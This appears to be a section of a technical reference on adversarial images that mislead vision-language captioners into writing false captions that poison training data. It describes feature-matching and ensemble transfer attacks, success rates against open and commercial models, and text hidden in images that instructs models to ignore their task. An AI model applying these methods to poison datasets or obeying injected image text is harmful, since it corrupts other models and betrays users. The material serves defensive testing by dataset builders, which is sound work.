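When Wu and colleagues altered pictures to fool eight public encoders, LLaVA gave the intended caption 73% of the time, BLIP-3 81% and CogVLM 19%. If LLaVA wrote the captions and the trained model used a frozen copy of CogVLM's encoder, about 59% of the pictures would become false pairs, because they would fool LLaVA but not the encoder. With BLIP-3's encoder, only about 14% would. These figures are rough because a model can fail to give the intended caption even if its encoder didn't register the picture's real subject. Pictures that fool one encoder are also probably more likely than average to fool another, which would lower both figures.

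The same dataset could therefore be nearly harmless to one vision-language model and damaging to another. A builder who trains a single model can compare its encoder with the captioner's, though outsiders can't do this if the captioner is closed, like GPT-4V. Someone who publishes a dataset can't know which encoders other people will use, so finding no damage in their own model is poor evidence that the dataset is safe for others.

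### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test the whole process, in which a captioner writes false text about an altered image and an instruction-tuned model then learns from that text. The closest experiments each test part of it.

| Work | What the attacker supplied | Source of the training text | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Images | Captioners | Image generators |
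| Shan and colleagues, re-captioning test | Images and text | BLIP, replacing the attacker's text | Image generators |
| *Shadowcast* | Images and text | The attacker | Vision-language models |
| Guo and colleagues | Images | Existing datasets | Vision-language models |

Newer work on defences hasn't filled the gap. Li and colleagues tested their defence in 19 attack configurations, nine of them involving the fine-tuning of vision-language models, but they assume the attacker can insert or modify image–text pairs. That assumption doesn't cover an attacker who controls only the image and has to get the text from the builder's captioner.

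The experiment could be small, since *Shadowcast* got clear results with a few thousand training pairs. A research group could caption one set of altered pictures twice, once with a captioner that shares the trained model's encoder and once with one that doesn't, and then train a model on each set of captioned pictures. If the shared-encoder argument is right, the first model should still recognize ordinary statues and the second should start calling them cats. Repeating both runs with a trainable encoder would show whether the protection lasts.

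Builders of instruction data have good evidence that captioners can write false text and that false associations can corrupt a vision-language model, but no one has measured the two together. Until someone does, it would be unwise to rely on a shared encoder as a defence, and equally wrong to apply the success rates from image generators to instruction-tuned models.

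## Measuring how far an open captioner can be steered

Anyone can download the weights of an open captioner, so a dataset builder can attack a private copy just as an outsider would and count the false captions. The key measure is the *mislabel rate*, the share of altered images for which the captioner writes the intended false description. Published rates range from about 2% to nearly 100%. Differences between captioners probably explain part of this range, but part comes from which images the researchers chose, how much control they wanted over the captions and what they counted as success.

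### Feature matching

The basic attack by Wu and colleagues is a form of *feature matching* that pulls the encoder's features of the statue photograph toward those of the cat photograph. In each of many small steps, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would bring the two sets of features closer, moves all the values slightly in the helpful direction, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. The calculation requires the encoder's weights.

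A rough calculation shows why such small changes are enough. If a picture has n color values that all affect the distance between the features about equally, moving each one by the full budget ε in the helpful direction has a total effect proportional to n × ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so its typical effect grows only with √n × ε. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels has about 339,000 color values, so the deliberate change would be nearly 600 times as effective as equally faint noise. Real encoders are more complicated, but deliberate changes still have more effect on them than noise does.

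The search leaves out the language model and the captioning prompt, so the attack takes little computation. Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds on one high-end graphics processor to alter a picture for Qwen2.5-VL using only its encoder. Searching through the whole model took more than 20 minutes and failed.

Without them, the attacker also can't choose the sentence and gets roughly what the captioner would have written about the cat photograph, which is about all a poisoner needs. Wu and colleagues preferred this method to aiming at a chosen text because it misled captioners more strongly and produced captions detailed enough to pass a filter for vague ones.

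### Deciding whether a caption counts as false

Wu and colleagues count an altered picture as mislabeled only if its caption meets three conditions:

1. It doesn't contain the name of the visible concept.
2. It contains the name of the written concept.
3. Its CLIP score is higher with the imitated photograph than with the original one.

Suppose the captioner describes the altered statue photograph as "a gray cat sitting on a stone pedestal", and this caption scores 0.27 with the cat photograph and 0.08 with the statue photograph. The caption includes "cat", omits "statue", and scores higher with the cat photograph, so the attack succeeded.

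The two conditions about names use exact matching, ignoring only differences such as singular and plural. "A kitten on a stone pedestal" would count as a failure, as would "a cat beside a statue", which mentions a cat where there is none. Both captions could still do similar damage, so the mislabel rate probably understates the number of harmful captions. The CLIP condition guards against the opposite error, such as counting a caption as a success when it avoids the word "statue" but mainly describes "a marble sculpture" and mentions a cat only in passing.

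The exact threshold for the CLIP condition matters little. With scores multiplied by 100, the score with the imitated photograph minus the score with the original is about −27 for ordinary pictures. This difference was above +15 for 90% of the altered pictures and between −5 and +5 for only about 1%.

Two ratios then describe how complete the switch was. Write c′ for the caption of the altered picture, c_t for the captioner's ordinary caption of the cat photograph x_t, and c_r for its ordinary caption of the original statue photograph x_r:

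adversarial alignment = sim(x_t, c′) / sim(x_t, c_t)

benign alignment = sim(x_r, c′) / sim(x_r, c_r)

Here sim is the CLIP score, and the researchers average each ratio over many pictures. If c_t scores 0.30 with the cat photograph, the invented caption has an adversarial alignment of 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90, so it fits the photograph almost as well as a genuine caption would. If c_r scores 0.32 with the statue photograph, the benign alignment is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. The invented caption's mention of a pedestal raises the benign alignment, because the statue stands on one.

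A benign alignment near zero means that the caption describes almost nothing in the real picture. Another version of CLIP may score even an unrelated caption well above zero, so anyone who uses one should first score some randomly chosen captions.

### White-box results for three captioners

Wu and colleagues tested three open captioners on two image sets, LAION Aesthetics and Photo-Concept-Bucket. For each set they used 25 pairs of concepts and a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255.

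| Image set | Captioner | Mislabel rate | Adversarial alignment | Benign alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION Aesthetics | LLaVA | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| LAION Aesthetics | BLIP-3 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| LAION Aesthetics | CogVLM | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | LLaVA | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | BLIP-3 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

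The two alignment columns cover only the pictures that the captioner mislabeled. They show that when the attack succeeds, its effect is almost complete, but high alignment doesn't make up for a low mislabel rate.

The image set made far more difference than the captioner. Wu and colleagues suggest that the detailed photographs in Photo-Concept-Bucket leave more room to hide a perturbation than the pictures in LAION Aesthetics, many of which show a single object on a mostly empty background. If they are right, product shots on white would be harder to attack than street scenes. But they didn't test this explanation separately, and the sets differ in other ways. For example, the concept names came from existing captions in one set and from LLaVA's captions in the other.

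Wu and colleagues also gave CogVLM five captioning prompts. One asked for as few words as possible, another for the most detailed caption, and another told the model not to speculate. Adversarial alignment stayed between 0.94 and 0.98 and benign alignment at 0.04, as expected if the attack does not depend on the prompt. But the paper reports only these two ratios for this test. If they again cover only the mislabeled pictures, a prompt that prevented half of the false captions could leave both ratios unchanged. There is no particular reason to expect that such a prompt exists, but a builder can easily check.

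To test the effect of the budget, the researchers tried to make CogVLM mislabel eight pictures for each of the 25 pairs, at budgets from 2 to 32 out of 255. The mislabel rate reached 91% at a budget of 16 and rose little after that. At a budget of 2, adversarial alignment was only 0.6, but benign alignment was already low. So a tiny change can be enough to remove the statue from the caption, which might satisfy an artist, without producing the good description of the target that the shoe company would need.

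### How much the choice of pictures helps

These rates come from photographs that favor the attacker. Wu and colleagues drew their concepts from the 100 most common in each set, and used only photographs that CLIP matched to their concept with a confidence above 0.99. Both photographs in a pair were clear examples of a common thing with an ordinary name. The cat photograph gives the attacker distinct features to imitate, and the captioner is likely to use the exact word that the test checks for. A saboteur who can pick any picture would also choose clear examples, but an artist who wants to protect a finished painting of a crowded market can't.

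Zini and colleagues tested less favorable image pairs, matching 1,000 ImageNet photographs with others at random. At a budget close to Wu and colleagues', only 41% of the attacks produced the intended description on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL to 25% and made little difference to the other three.

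Zini and colleagues attribute the low rates to the distance between unrelated pictures, such as a dog in a meadow and a bedside lamp. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues also matched concepts at random, producing pairs like cow and sunflower. The difference could also come from the clearer photographs, the older captioners or the scoring, which Zini and colleagues did by having a small language model judge whether two descriptions shared the same main idea. Nobody seems to have run both procedures on the same captioner, so a builder can't apply either set of figures to a model that neither group tested.

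### Changing one detail

Everything so far concerns the main subject of a picture. An attacker might instead want the captioner to describe the scene correctly except for one detail, such as a person's age or an extra object. Someone checking captions by eye would find the error harder to notice, since most of the caption would be true.

Feature matching isn't well suited to changing just one part of a scene. The encoder's features for each small square of the image, called *patch features*, also carry information about the whole image, so moving them toward another picture tends to change everything at once. *V-Attack* (2025) attributes the limited precision of earlier attacks to this mixing. It instead targets *value features*, the numbers each square contributes when the encoder's attention layers combine the squares, and reports much finer control over single parts of a scene.

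*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) gives an example of a partly false caption. The picture shows a bench covered in colorful mosaic tiles, and the attacker's target was a dog on a bed. GPT-4 described the tiles, the built-in lights and the red cushion, but added a small dog curled up on the cushion. If the visible concept was "bench", this caption would fail Wu and colleagues' test because it still names the bench. Training on it would still teach a model that an empty bench has a dog on it.

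Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, altered 518 pictures to make four open models answer no when asked whether a visible object was present. The models wrongly denied the object at most 7% of the time with the original pictures, and at least 98.9% of the time with pictures altered within a perturbation budget of only 4 out of 255.

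Those figures overstate how precisely the attack removes one object. In the published examples, the models often misdescribed the rest of the picture too. One model answered that there was no train and described a truck on a dirt road. Another, given a picture of an airplane in a clear sky, answered that there was no airplane and described a distorted, pixelated pattern, which suggests that it detected the alteration itself. A yes-or-no question is also easier to control than a free caption, where the prompt doesn't specify which objects to mention. There is good evidence that an attacker can make a model give a false answer about one object, but weaker evidence that the rest of a long caption would stay accurate.

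### Dictating the words

An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to include the language model in the search. The attacker then looks for the pixel change that makes the captioner most likely to write that sentence, computing its probability as the product of word probabilities given in the first section of this reference.

Wang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL with ten pictures, ten target sentences and five prompts, or 500 combinations per model. The attack succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. In one example, all four models used identical words to describe a photograph of a data center as a lonely teddy bear and a toy car on an empty subway seat. The perturbation budgets went no higher than 16 out of 255, and the researchers consider the altered pictures visually indistinguishable from the originals.

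"Exact words" slightly overstates those success rates, because GPT-4o judged whether each answer had been manipulated toward the target sentence without requiring an exact match. Wang and colleagues also found that longer sentences were harder to produce and that the altered images worked poorly on models with a different design. The attack is therefore harder to use against a dataset builder who asks for 100-word captions than against one who asks for ten-word captions.

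The prompt matters too, because it is part of the calculation, and an attacker usually doesn't know which prompt the builder will use. Changing the prompt might therefore break some attacks, though probably not for long. Wang and colleagues show altered pictures that still produced the same wrong answer after someone rephrased the question, and *Attention Hijacking* (2026) aims to get one fixed response from a picture whatever the question, again with full access to the model.

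These results also change how to read the 2% that Zini and colleagues measured on Phi-3.5-Vision. They call the model highly robust, but Wang and colleagues dictated sentences to a Phi-3 model at least 78% of the time. The versions and scoring differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the low figure more likely reflects a method that suits this family of models badly, and an attacker would use the other method. On LLaVA, Wang and colleagues' attack also failed completely with a standard search method and worked only after they replaced it with a better one.

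#### One pattern for every picture

All these attacks need a separate calculation for each picture. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, calculated a single pattern that anyone could paste onto any picture. It replaces seven of the small squares the encoder cuts the image into, or about 1.2% of the image's area. Parekh reports success rates of 94% to 96% and says the attack can produce arbitrary captions.

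The experiments support a narrower claim because Parekh tested only BLIP, an older captioner, and every target had the form "a picture of a" followed by a chosen term. One published example, made with three squares instead of seven, produced the caption "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", where "bottle" was the chosen term. The attack had inserted a word into an otherwise ordinary description but had not controlled the whole caption. For ordinary terms, the attack succeeded 52% of the time on average with three squares and 84% with five. Each single-term rate is based on 50 test pictures, so a measured rate of 94% could reflect a true rate from about 84% to 98%.

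The change is also visible. Parekh's method doesn't limit how much a pixel can change within the chosen squares, so the squares look like small blocks of noise. A second version spreads the change over the whole picture, but has to alter 20% to 35% of the pixels. Neither version would meet the usual standard for an adversarial image if a person looked closely, although it's possible that nobody would check the pictures in a set of a million.

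BLIP is still relevant because its captions remain in older datasets. For a builder who labels new pictures with a current captioner, *CaptionFool* is a reason to test that captioner, but it does not show how the captioner would respond.

### Words and logos placed in the picture

An attacker can also add text to the picture. A sticker with the word "cat" on the statue's base requires no calculation or access to the captioner's weights, and its effect depends on how the captioner uses the word.

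If the captioner writes "a statue with a sticker that reads 'cat'", the caption is true and the pair is good training data. The caption is false only if the captioner treats the word as the subject or follows it as an instruction. When the pixels are altered instead, a caption that mentions "cat" is false, because nothing a person can see in the picture justifies the word.

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested whether models that can read an instruction in an image also follow it. He added text to a photograph of a tiger, instructing the model to say hello instead of describing the image. All the models could read the text when he asked about it. The smaller ones, including versions of LLaVA up to 32 billion parameters, still described the tiger, while the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4 said hello. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed a harder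 instruction to act as if the tiger were a cat. The test used only one photograph, and newer small models may well follow such instructions more often. But it raises the possibility that a builder who moves to a more capable captioner could become more exposed to instructions written in images.

Zhu then made the text faint enough to fit a perturbation budget and tried it on 500 photographs of cats and dogs. Without an attack, the large LLaVA model chose the correct breed from four answers 91% of the time. In the hidden text, Zhu told the model to give a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often it gave that answer, alongside the results of two pixel attacks that Zhu prepared on a smaller LLaVA model.

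| Budget | Faint text, best version | Pixel attacks on the original file | Pixel attacks on the processed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 255 | 37.6% | 4.0–4.2% | 6.0–7.8% |
| 16 out of 255 | 65.4% | 4.8% | 8.2–11.8% |
| 32 out of 255 | 76.6% | 5.4% | 9.4–12.6% |

If the model's ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong answers, it would pick any one of them 3% of the time without an attack. The pixel attacks on the original file therefore achieved almost nothing. They succeeded slightly more often when Zhu altered the image after the model's software had resized and divided it, but someone who puts a picture on a website can't do that.

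The comparison is unfair to pixel attacks in general, since Zhu didn't use the large model's weights, and the best text result comes from trying several font sizes. But Zhu also says the two LLaVA models use the same vision encoder, and one of the pixel attacks failed even though it aimed directly at that encoder's features. A shared encoder evidently doesn't guarantee that an altered picture will affect both models the same way, at least when they process high-resolution pictures differently and the task is to tell similar breeds apart.

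Writing in an image can mislead a model without naming the false concept. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched a web dataset for words, logos and symbols that shift a model's judgment. They tested judgments of age, gender, smiling, country and aircraft model with CLIP, the related model SigLIP, and LLaVA. Medical symbols and the word "Retirement" made the models judge people to be older, and red-and-white designs made them more likely to match photographs to "Japan". The attacks succeeded up to 90% of the time, and combinations of text and symbols came close to 100% in some cases. LLaVA was somewhat less affected than CLIP.

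They also checked whether a logo might change the answer simply by covering something important. For each picture, they blanked out the same area without adding the logo, and kept the picture only if the model still classified it correctly. This makes it fairly safe to attribute the changed answers to the logo itself. But the models chose from a list of classes, so it remains unclear how often a captioner that can write anything would mention an age or a country at all.

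These mistakes can happen without an attacker. Web pictures often contain watermarks, brand names and logos, and the models learned the associations from such pictures. If a builder finds that captions in a set depend on logos in the pictures, the cause may be an ordinary flaw in the captioner, which is still worth fixing.

### Testing your own captioner

A builder can start from Wu and colleagues' published code to test feature matching on an open captioner. The test should run on a private copy, and the builder should record a hash of every altered picture so that none enters the training set.

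The sample should come from sources that outsiders can change and include both common and rare concepts that matter to the model being trained. Each concept should be paired with something an attacker might want written instead. The sample should also include cluttered pictures, but it helps to report their results separately, because only the results for clear pictures are comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

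Before altering any pictures, the builder should caption the originals with the same captioner version, prompt and image processing that the real pipeline uses. This *clean baseline* shows how often the captioner names the visible concept. If it writes "statue" for only 60% of ordinary statues, the absence of that word from an altered picture's caption is weak evidence that the alteration worked. A second baseline, with random noise of the same size as the perturbation budget, shows whether the captions change because of the targeted alteration or would change with any noise of that size.

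The altered pictures should then go through the pipeline as saved files, as an attacker's would. Feeding them directly to the encoder skips any compression and the resizing, which mattered a good deal in Zhu's experiment. A later section covers the effects of compression.

The builder should fix the success criterion before seeing the results, and keep two counts. The first is the number of captions that describe the written concept, with synonyms such as "kitten" allowed. The second is the number that are false about the main subject in any way, including those that mention both concepts. If a language model scores the captions, a person should check a sample of perhaps 100 without knowing which pictures were altered, because a judge that wrongly reports success 3% of the time can't reliably measure a mislabel rate of 2%.

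How many pictures to test depends on how precise the answer has to be.

| Pictures tested | Margin of error if half succeed | Highest plausible rate if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±6 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.3% |

The last column uses the *rule of three*, which says that after n failures and no successes, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If an attack fails on all 100 test pictures, its true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who placed 10,000 pictures would get about 300 false pairs.

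For other results, the *Wilson interval* works well even when the rate is near 0% or 100%. If a share p of n pictures succeeded, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With 140 successes out of 200, this gives 63% to 76%.

The formula assumes that the pictures are independent, and they usually aren't. If one statue is easy to turn into a cat, the next one probably is too. With m pictures for each pair of concepts and a correlation ρ between the results within a pair, the sample is worth only about

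n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent pictures. If the 200 pictures consisted of 25 pairs with eight pictures each, and ρ were 0.3, they would be worth about 65, and the interval would widen to between 58% and 80%. It is therefore better to test many pairs with a few pictures each than a few pairs with many.

Even a narrow interval applies only to the attack the builder ran. Phi-3.5-Vision would have passed a test based on feature matching alone, so a builder who gets a low rate should also try an attack that uses the whole model to search for an image, and one that places plain text in the picture. The highest of the three rates is the one to plan with, though a better search method could raise it.

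## Measuring how far a closed captioner can be steered

A closed captioner returns only a caption, so an attacker can't calculate how each pixel changes the captioner's features. Instead, the attacker prepares the picture on one or more open encoders, called *surrogate models*, and hopes it also misleads the closed captioner. If it does, the attack *transfers*. Pictures prepared on a single encoder seldom transfer. With better preparation, researchers in 2026 got GPT, Claude and Gemini models to describe the wrong thing about 45% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the attack, though their test was more lenient than the mislabel rate.

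### Why some pictures transfer and most don't

Many different pixel changes will move a statue's features toward a cat's on any one encoder. Some add faint traces of something most encoders have learned to associate with cats. Others exploit accidents of that encoder's training and have no effect on any other. The search picks whichever changes reduce the distance between the features fastest, so it uses many that work only on that encoder. Wu and colleagues call this overfitting to the attacked captioner.

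To prevent it, they had the search satisfy several encoders at once:

minimise (1/K) × Σₖ Dist(φₖ(x_r + δ), φₖ(x_t)), subject to |δ| < ε

Here φ₁ to φ_K are the surrogate encoders, and the other symbols are the same as in the basic attack. A change to the image lowers all K terms only if it works on every encoder.

A simplified calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose encoder k gives s + uₖ as the direction in which to move the pixels, where s is common to all encoders and uₖ is specific to encoder k. If the specific parts are unrelated and have typical size σ, their average over K encoders has size σ/√K. With eight encoders, that average shrinks to about 35% of σ, while s stays the same. Real encoders often share training data and design, so their specific parts probably cancel less than this.

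The method works on a closed captioner only if that captioner also shares s. Wu and colleagues expected that it would, because captioners commonly use some variant of the vision transformer, a type of encoder that cuts a picture into squares. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model, so they can only check this by trying the method on it.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that used one surrogate encoder with attacks that used three. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, here vision-language models.) On GPT-5.4, an earlier attack called M-Attack succeeded 23.4% of the time with three encoders and 2% with one. The paper's own attack succeeded 44.5% of the time with three encoders and 6% with one on GPT-5.4, and 76.8% and 23% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6. An attack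 that uses a single encoder can therefore still succeed, and the figure of under 1% may be too low for newer attacks.

Other improvements also keep the search from relying on one encoder's habits:

- Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, vary the brightness and color of the picture during the search, so that the alteration doesn't depend on exact pixel values. Without this step, average success on six closed models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.
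- Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, match features from the encoder's middle layers as well as its last one. (This isn't the Wang group that dictated sentences to open models.) Without the middle layers, success fell from 69% to 36% on GPT-5.4, but only from 94% to 90% on the open model LLaVA.
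- Yuan and colleagues smooth out the fine-grained part of each recommended change, which they consider the most peculiar to the surrogate. This helped on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but success on Gemini 3 Flash was slightly higher without it.

The first two tests used only 100 pairs of pictures, so differences of a few points mean little, but these drops are much larger.

The last part of Jia and colleagues' method matches parts of the altered picture with corresponding parts of the target. They prove that, under certain assumptions, one step of this matching moves the closed model further toward the target than matching every part with every other part. One assumption concerns how the closed model responds to changes in the picture, and they acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish that any real closed model meets it.

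### Azure, Vertex AI and three stand-ins

Wu and colleagues used eight open encoders to prepare adversarial images, then tested the images on five captioners. Three were the open captioners from their earlier tests, which they attacked this time without using the models' weights. The other two were commercial services.

| Captioner | Mislabel rate | Adversarial alignment | Benign alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
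| BLIP-3 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| LLaVA | 73% | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Google Vertex AI | 45% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Microsoft Azure | 42% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| CogVLM | 19% | 0.64 | 0.18 |

LLaVA's encoder comes from OpenAI's CLIP family, and the eight surrogates used to build the attack included all four of OpenAI's CLIP models, so CogVLM is probably a better guide to how an unfamiliar captioner would respond. Wu and colleagues attribute CogVLM's low rate to a newer encoder, trained differently from most of the surrogates. Yet both commercial services gave the false description more than twice as often as CogVLM did, so one resistant open model is weak evidence that closed ones are resistant.

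The successful captions were also less complete than in the white-box tests. A caption might name the cat, for example, but omit the sofa, the window and the color of the fur. Adversarial alignment was at least 0.90 in the white-box tests, whereas Google's false captions fitted the imitated photograph only 58% as well as Google's ordinary caption for that photograph.

The choice of subjects may have favored the attack. Wu and colleagues used the same four pairs of concepts as in their tests of defenses. They had chosen those pairs for producing the most false captions in the white-box setting, where the attacker has the model's weights. The same pairs may not be the easiest to attack without the weights, but the rates for Azure and Vertex AI could well be lower for an ordinary mixture of subjects.

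The paper's abstract reports a higher attack success rate, "over 73%" against the two commercial services. That figure comes from the later poisoning test, which measures how often an image generator failed on an attacked concept after training on the false captions. For that test, Wu and colleagues used only pictures already known to have fooled the service. A newly prepared picture had a 45% chance of fooling Google's captioner.

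An attacker who can use the same service can also select the pictures that work. In 2025, Microsoft charged $0.60 and Google $1.50 per 1,000 captions, and Wu and colleagues needed about five queries to check whether a picture worked. To collect 125 working pictures, an attacker would have to prepare about 300 for Azure or 280 for Vertex AI. The captions would cost about $0.90 on Azure or $2.10 on Vertex AI.

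Such a small number of queries is also hard for the service to detect. Existing detectors look for the thousands of similar queries an attacker sends when using the service to compute a perturbation. Here the attacker computes the perturbation elsewhere and uses the service only to check the result.

Selection requires querying the target captioner, though. If outsiders can't query the one that a company such as OpenAI or Google uses in-house, they have to place pictures without knowing which ones fool it. None of the rates in this section comes from an in-house captioner, and a company's public model may behave differently from its internal one.

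### GPT-5, Claude and Gemini

The three 2026 papers all tested general-purpose models, which a builder can also use as captioners. Their test conditions are similar enough to compare with one another but quite different from those of Wu and colleagues.

| Study | Test pictures | Budget | Judge | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Photographs for four selected pairs of concepts | 16 out of 255 | Word matching and CLIP | Caption names the written concept, omits the visible one and fits the imitated photograph better |
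| Yuan and colleagues | 1,000 random pairs | 16 out of 255 | GPT-4o | Similarity above 0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 random pairs | 16 out of 255 | A language model | Similarity above 0.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | 1,000 random pairs | 16 out of 255 | GPT-4o | Similarity of 0.5 or more |

The newer studies pair each picture to be altered, taken from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with a target picture from COCO. The closed model captions the altered picture and the target picture, and the judge rates how similar the two captions are from 0 to 1.

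The next table gives the success rate of each group's own attack, which was the strongest in its tests on these models.

| Model | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | | 92.5% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.9% | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | | | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 61.4% |
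| Claude 4.6 (version not specified) | | 69.2% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | | |
| Claude 4.7 | | 76.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash for Yuan) | 67.4% | 81.3% | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | | |
| Gemini 3.1 (Flash-Lite for Jia) | | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | | | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 81.2% |

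In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested the five newest models (the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash). The average was 66.7%.

The three papers' results for older attacks agree closely. M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 23.4%, 23.0% and 21.9% of cases, and its successor, M-Attack-v2, in 37.9%, 36.9% and 38.3%. This agreement is reassuring about the test procedure, even though two of the papers share an author. But the figures in the table above come from the groups that invented the attacks, and none of the three groups reran another's new attack.

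The results for M-Attack are a reason for caution about such figures. The title of the 2025 paper that introduced it gave a success rate of over 90% on models including GPT-4o, but Wang and colleagues measured 68.1% when they ran it on GPT-4o. Different pictures or a different definition of success could explain the gap. Still, a builder who had relied on the title would have expected many more false captions than Wang and colleagues found.

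The perturbation budget matters much more when the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded on average 4% of the time at a budget of 4 out of 255, 28% at 8, 60% at 16 and 80% at 32. A white-box attack made open models deny visible objects almost every time at a budget of 4. An attacker without the weights therefore has to make larger changes, which a person or a filter is more likely to notice.

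At 16 out of 255, the change may already be visible in some pictures. Jia and colleagues describe their pictures as visually close to the originals. They didn't measure image quality over the full set, but they report two measures for three examples. The signal-to-noise ratio was 30.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 7 out of 255 per pixel value. The structural similarity score, which equals 1 for identical pictures, averaged 0.77.

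Letting the model reason doesn't protect it from the attack. When Yuan and colleagues repeated their test with reasoning switched on, the attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. They argue that the error enters when the model processes the image, so any later reasoning works from false evidence.

### Are newer models harder to fool?

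Comparing model generations requires using the same attack on each. The success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack fell from 92.5% on GPT-4o to 60.8% on GPT-5.4, and from 81.3% on Gemini 2.5 to 70.2% on Gemini 3.1, but rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. They conclude that updating a model doesn't necessarily make it more robust.

Jia and colleagues ran three attacks on a later set of models, which makes it easier to separate changes in the models from the quirks of one attack.

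| Attack | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-v2 | 45.4% | 32.3% | 72.3% | 66.9% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| MPCAttack | 45.3% | 31.5% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 67.3% | 71.3% |
| Jia and colleagues' own | 69.6% | 61.4% | 82.2% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 81.2% |

All three attacks succeeded less often on the newer GPT and Claude models and slightly more often on the newer Gemini model. The companies don't disclose enough about their encoders for anyone outside to know why. A new model might have a more robust encoder, or its encoder might just resemble the surrogates less. In the second case, an attacker could partly restore the success rate by choosing different surrogates.

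Attacks have improved at the same time. M-Attack, which dates from 2025, had a success rate of 68.1% on GPT-4o. On GPT-5.4, Jia and colleagues measured 21.9% for M-Attack and 67.2% for their own attack. OpenAI's models became much harder to fool with the old attack, but within about a year a better one brought the rate back to nearly where it was. A builder who chooses a captioner because it resisted last year's attacks is relying on evidence that may already be out of date.

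### What these studies count as success

The 0.5 threshold is lenient, and the judge's instructions make it more lenient. In the full instructions, which Jia and colleagues reproduce, the judge is told to ignore fine details and mainly check whether both captions have the same subject. Captions that share a subject but differ in perspective or lack details should score 0.5 to 0.7, and captions with the same subject and highly related descriptions should score 0.8 to 0.9. Only captions nearly identical in meaning should score 1.0.

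Suppose the closed model captions the target photograph "a gray cat sleeping on a red sofa beside a window" and the altered statue photograph "an orange cat chasing a ball across a kitchen floor". Both captions describe a cat but share almost nothing else, so under these instructions the second would probably score between 0.5 and 0.7. It would then pass at a threshold of 0.5 but fail at 0.9.

The failure at the strict 0.9 threshold hardly matters for training text. The picture shows a statue, so a model trained on this pair connects the word "cat" with a statue whether the false caption puts the cat on a sofa or in a kitchen. The strict threshold measures how well the attacker controls the details, which would matter to someone who wanted a particular scene or sentence.

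But the loose threshold can pass captions that are partly true of the picture. If the caption is "a cat lying at the foot of a marble statue in a garden", the judge might again give it more than 0.5, because it describes a cat and the instructions say that extra information shouldn't lower the score much unless it contradicts the other caption. This caption is false about the cat but true about the statue, so it is weaker poison. The judge can't detect this because it compares two captions and never receives the altered picture or a description of what it shows.

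A test for training text should compare the caption with the picture it will accompany. Wu and colleagues' conditions come closer to this, because they require the caption to omit the visible concept. They would accept the caption about the cat in the kitchen and reject the one about the cat beside the statue. A builder who also counts synonyms and partly false captions, as in the test for open captioners, gets a better estimate of the damage than from either similarity threshold.

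Captions that fail at 0.5 may still be false. If the captioner describes the altered statue as "a dog on a beach", the attacker has missed the target, but the training pair is still false. The 66.7% average therefore gives little information about the other third of captions.

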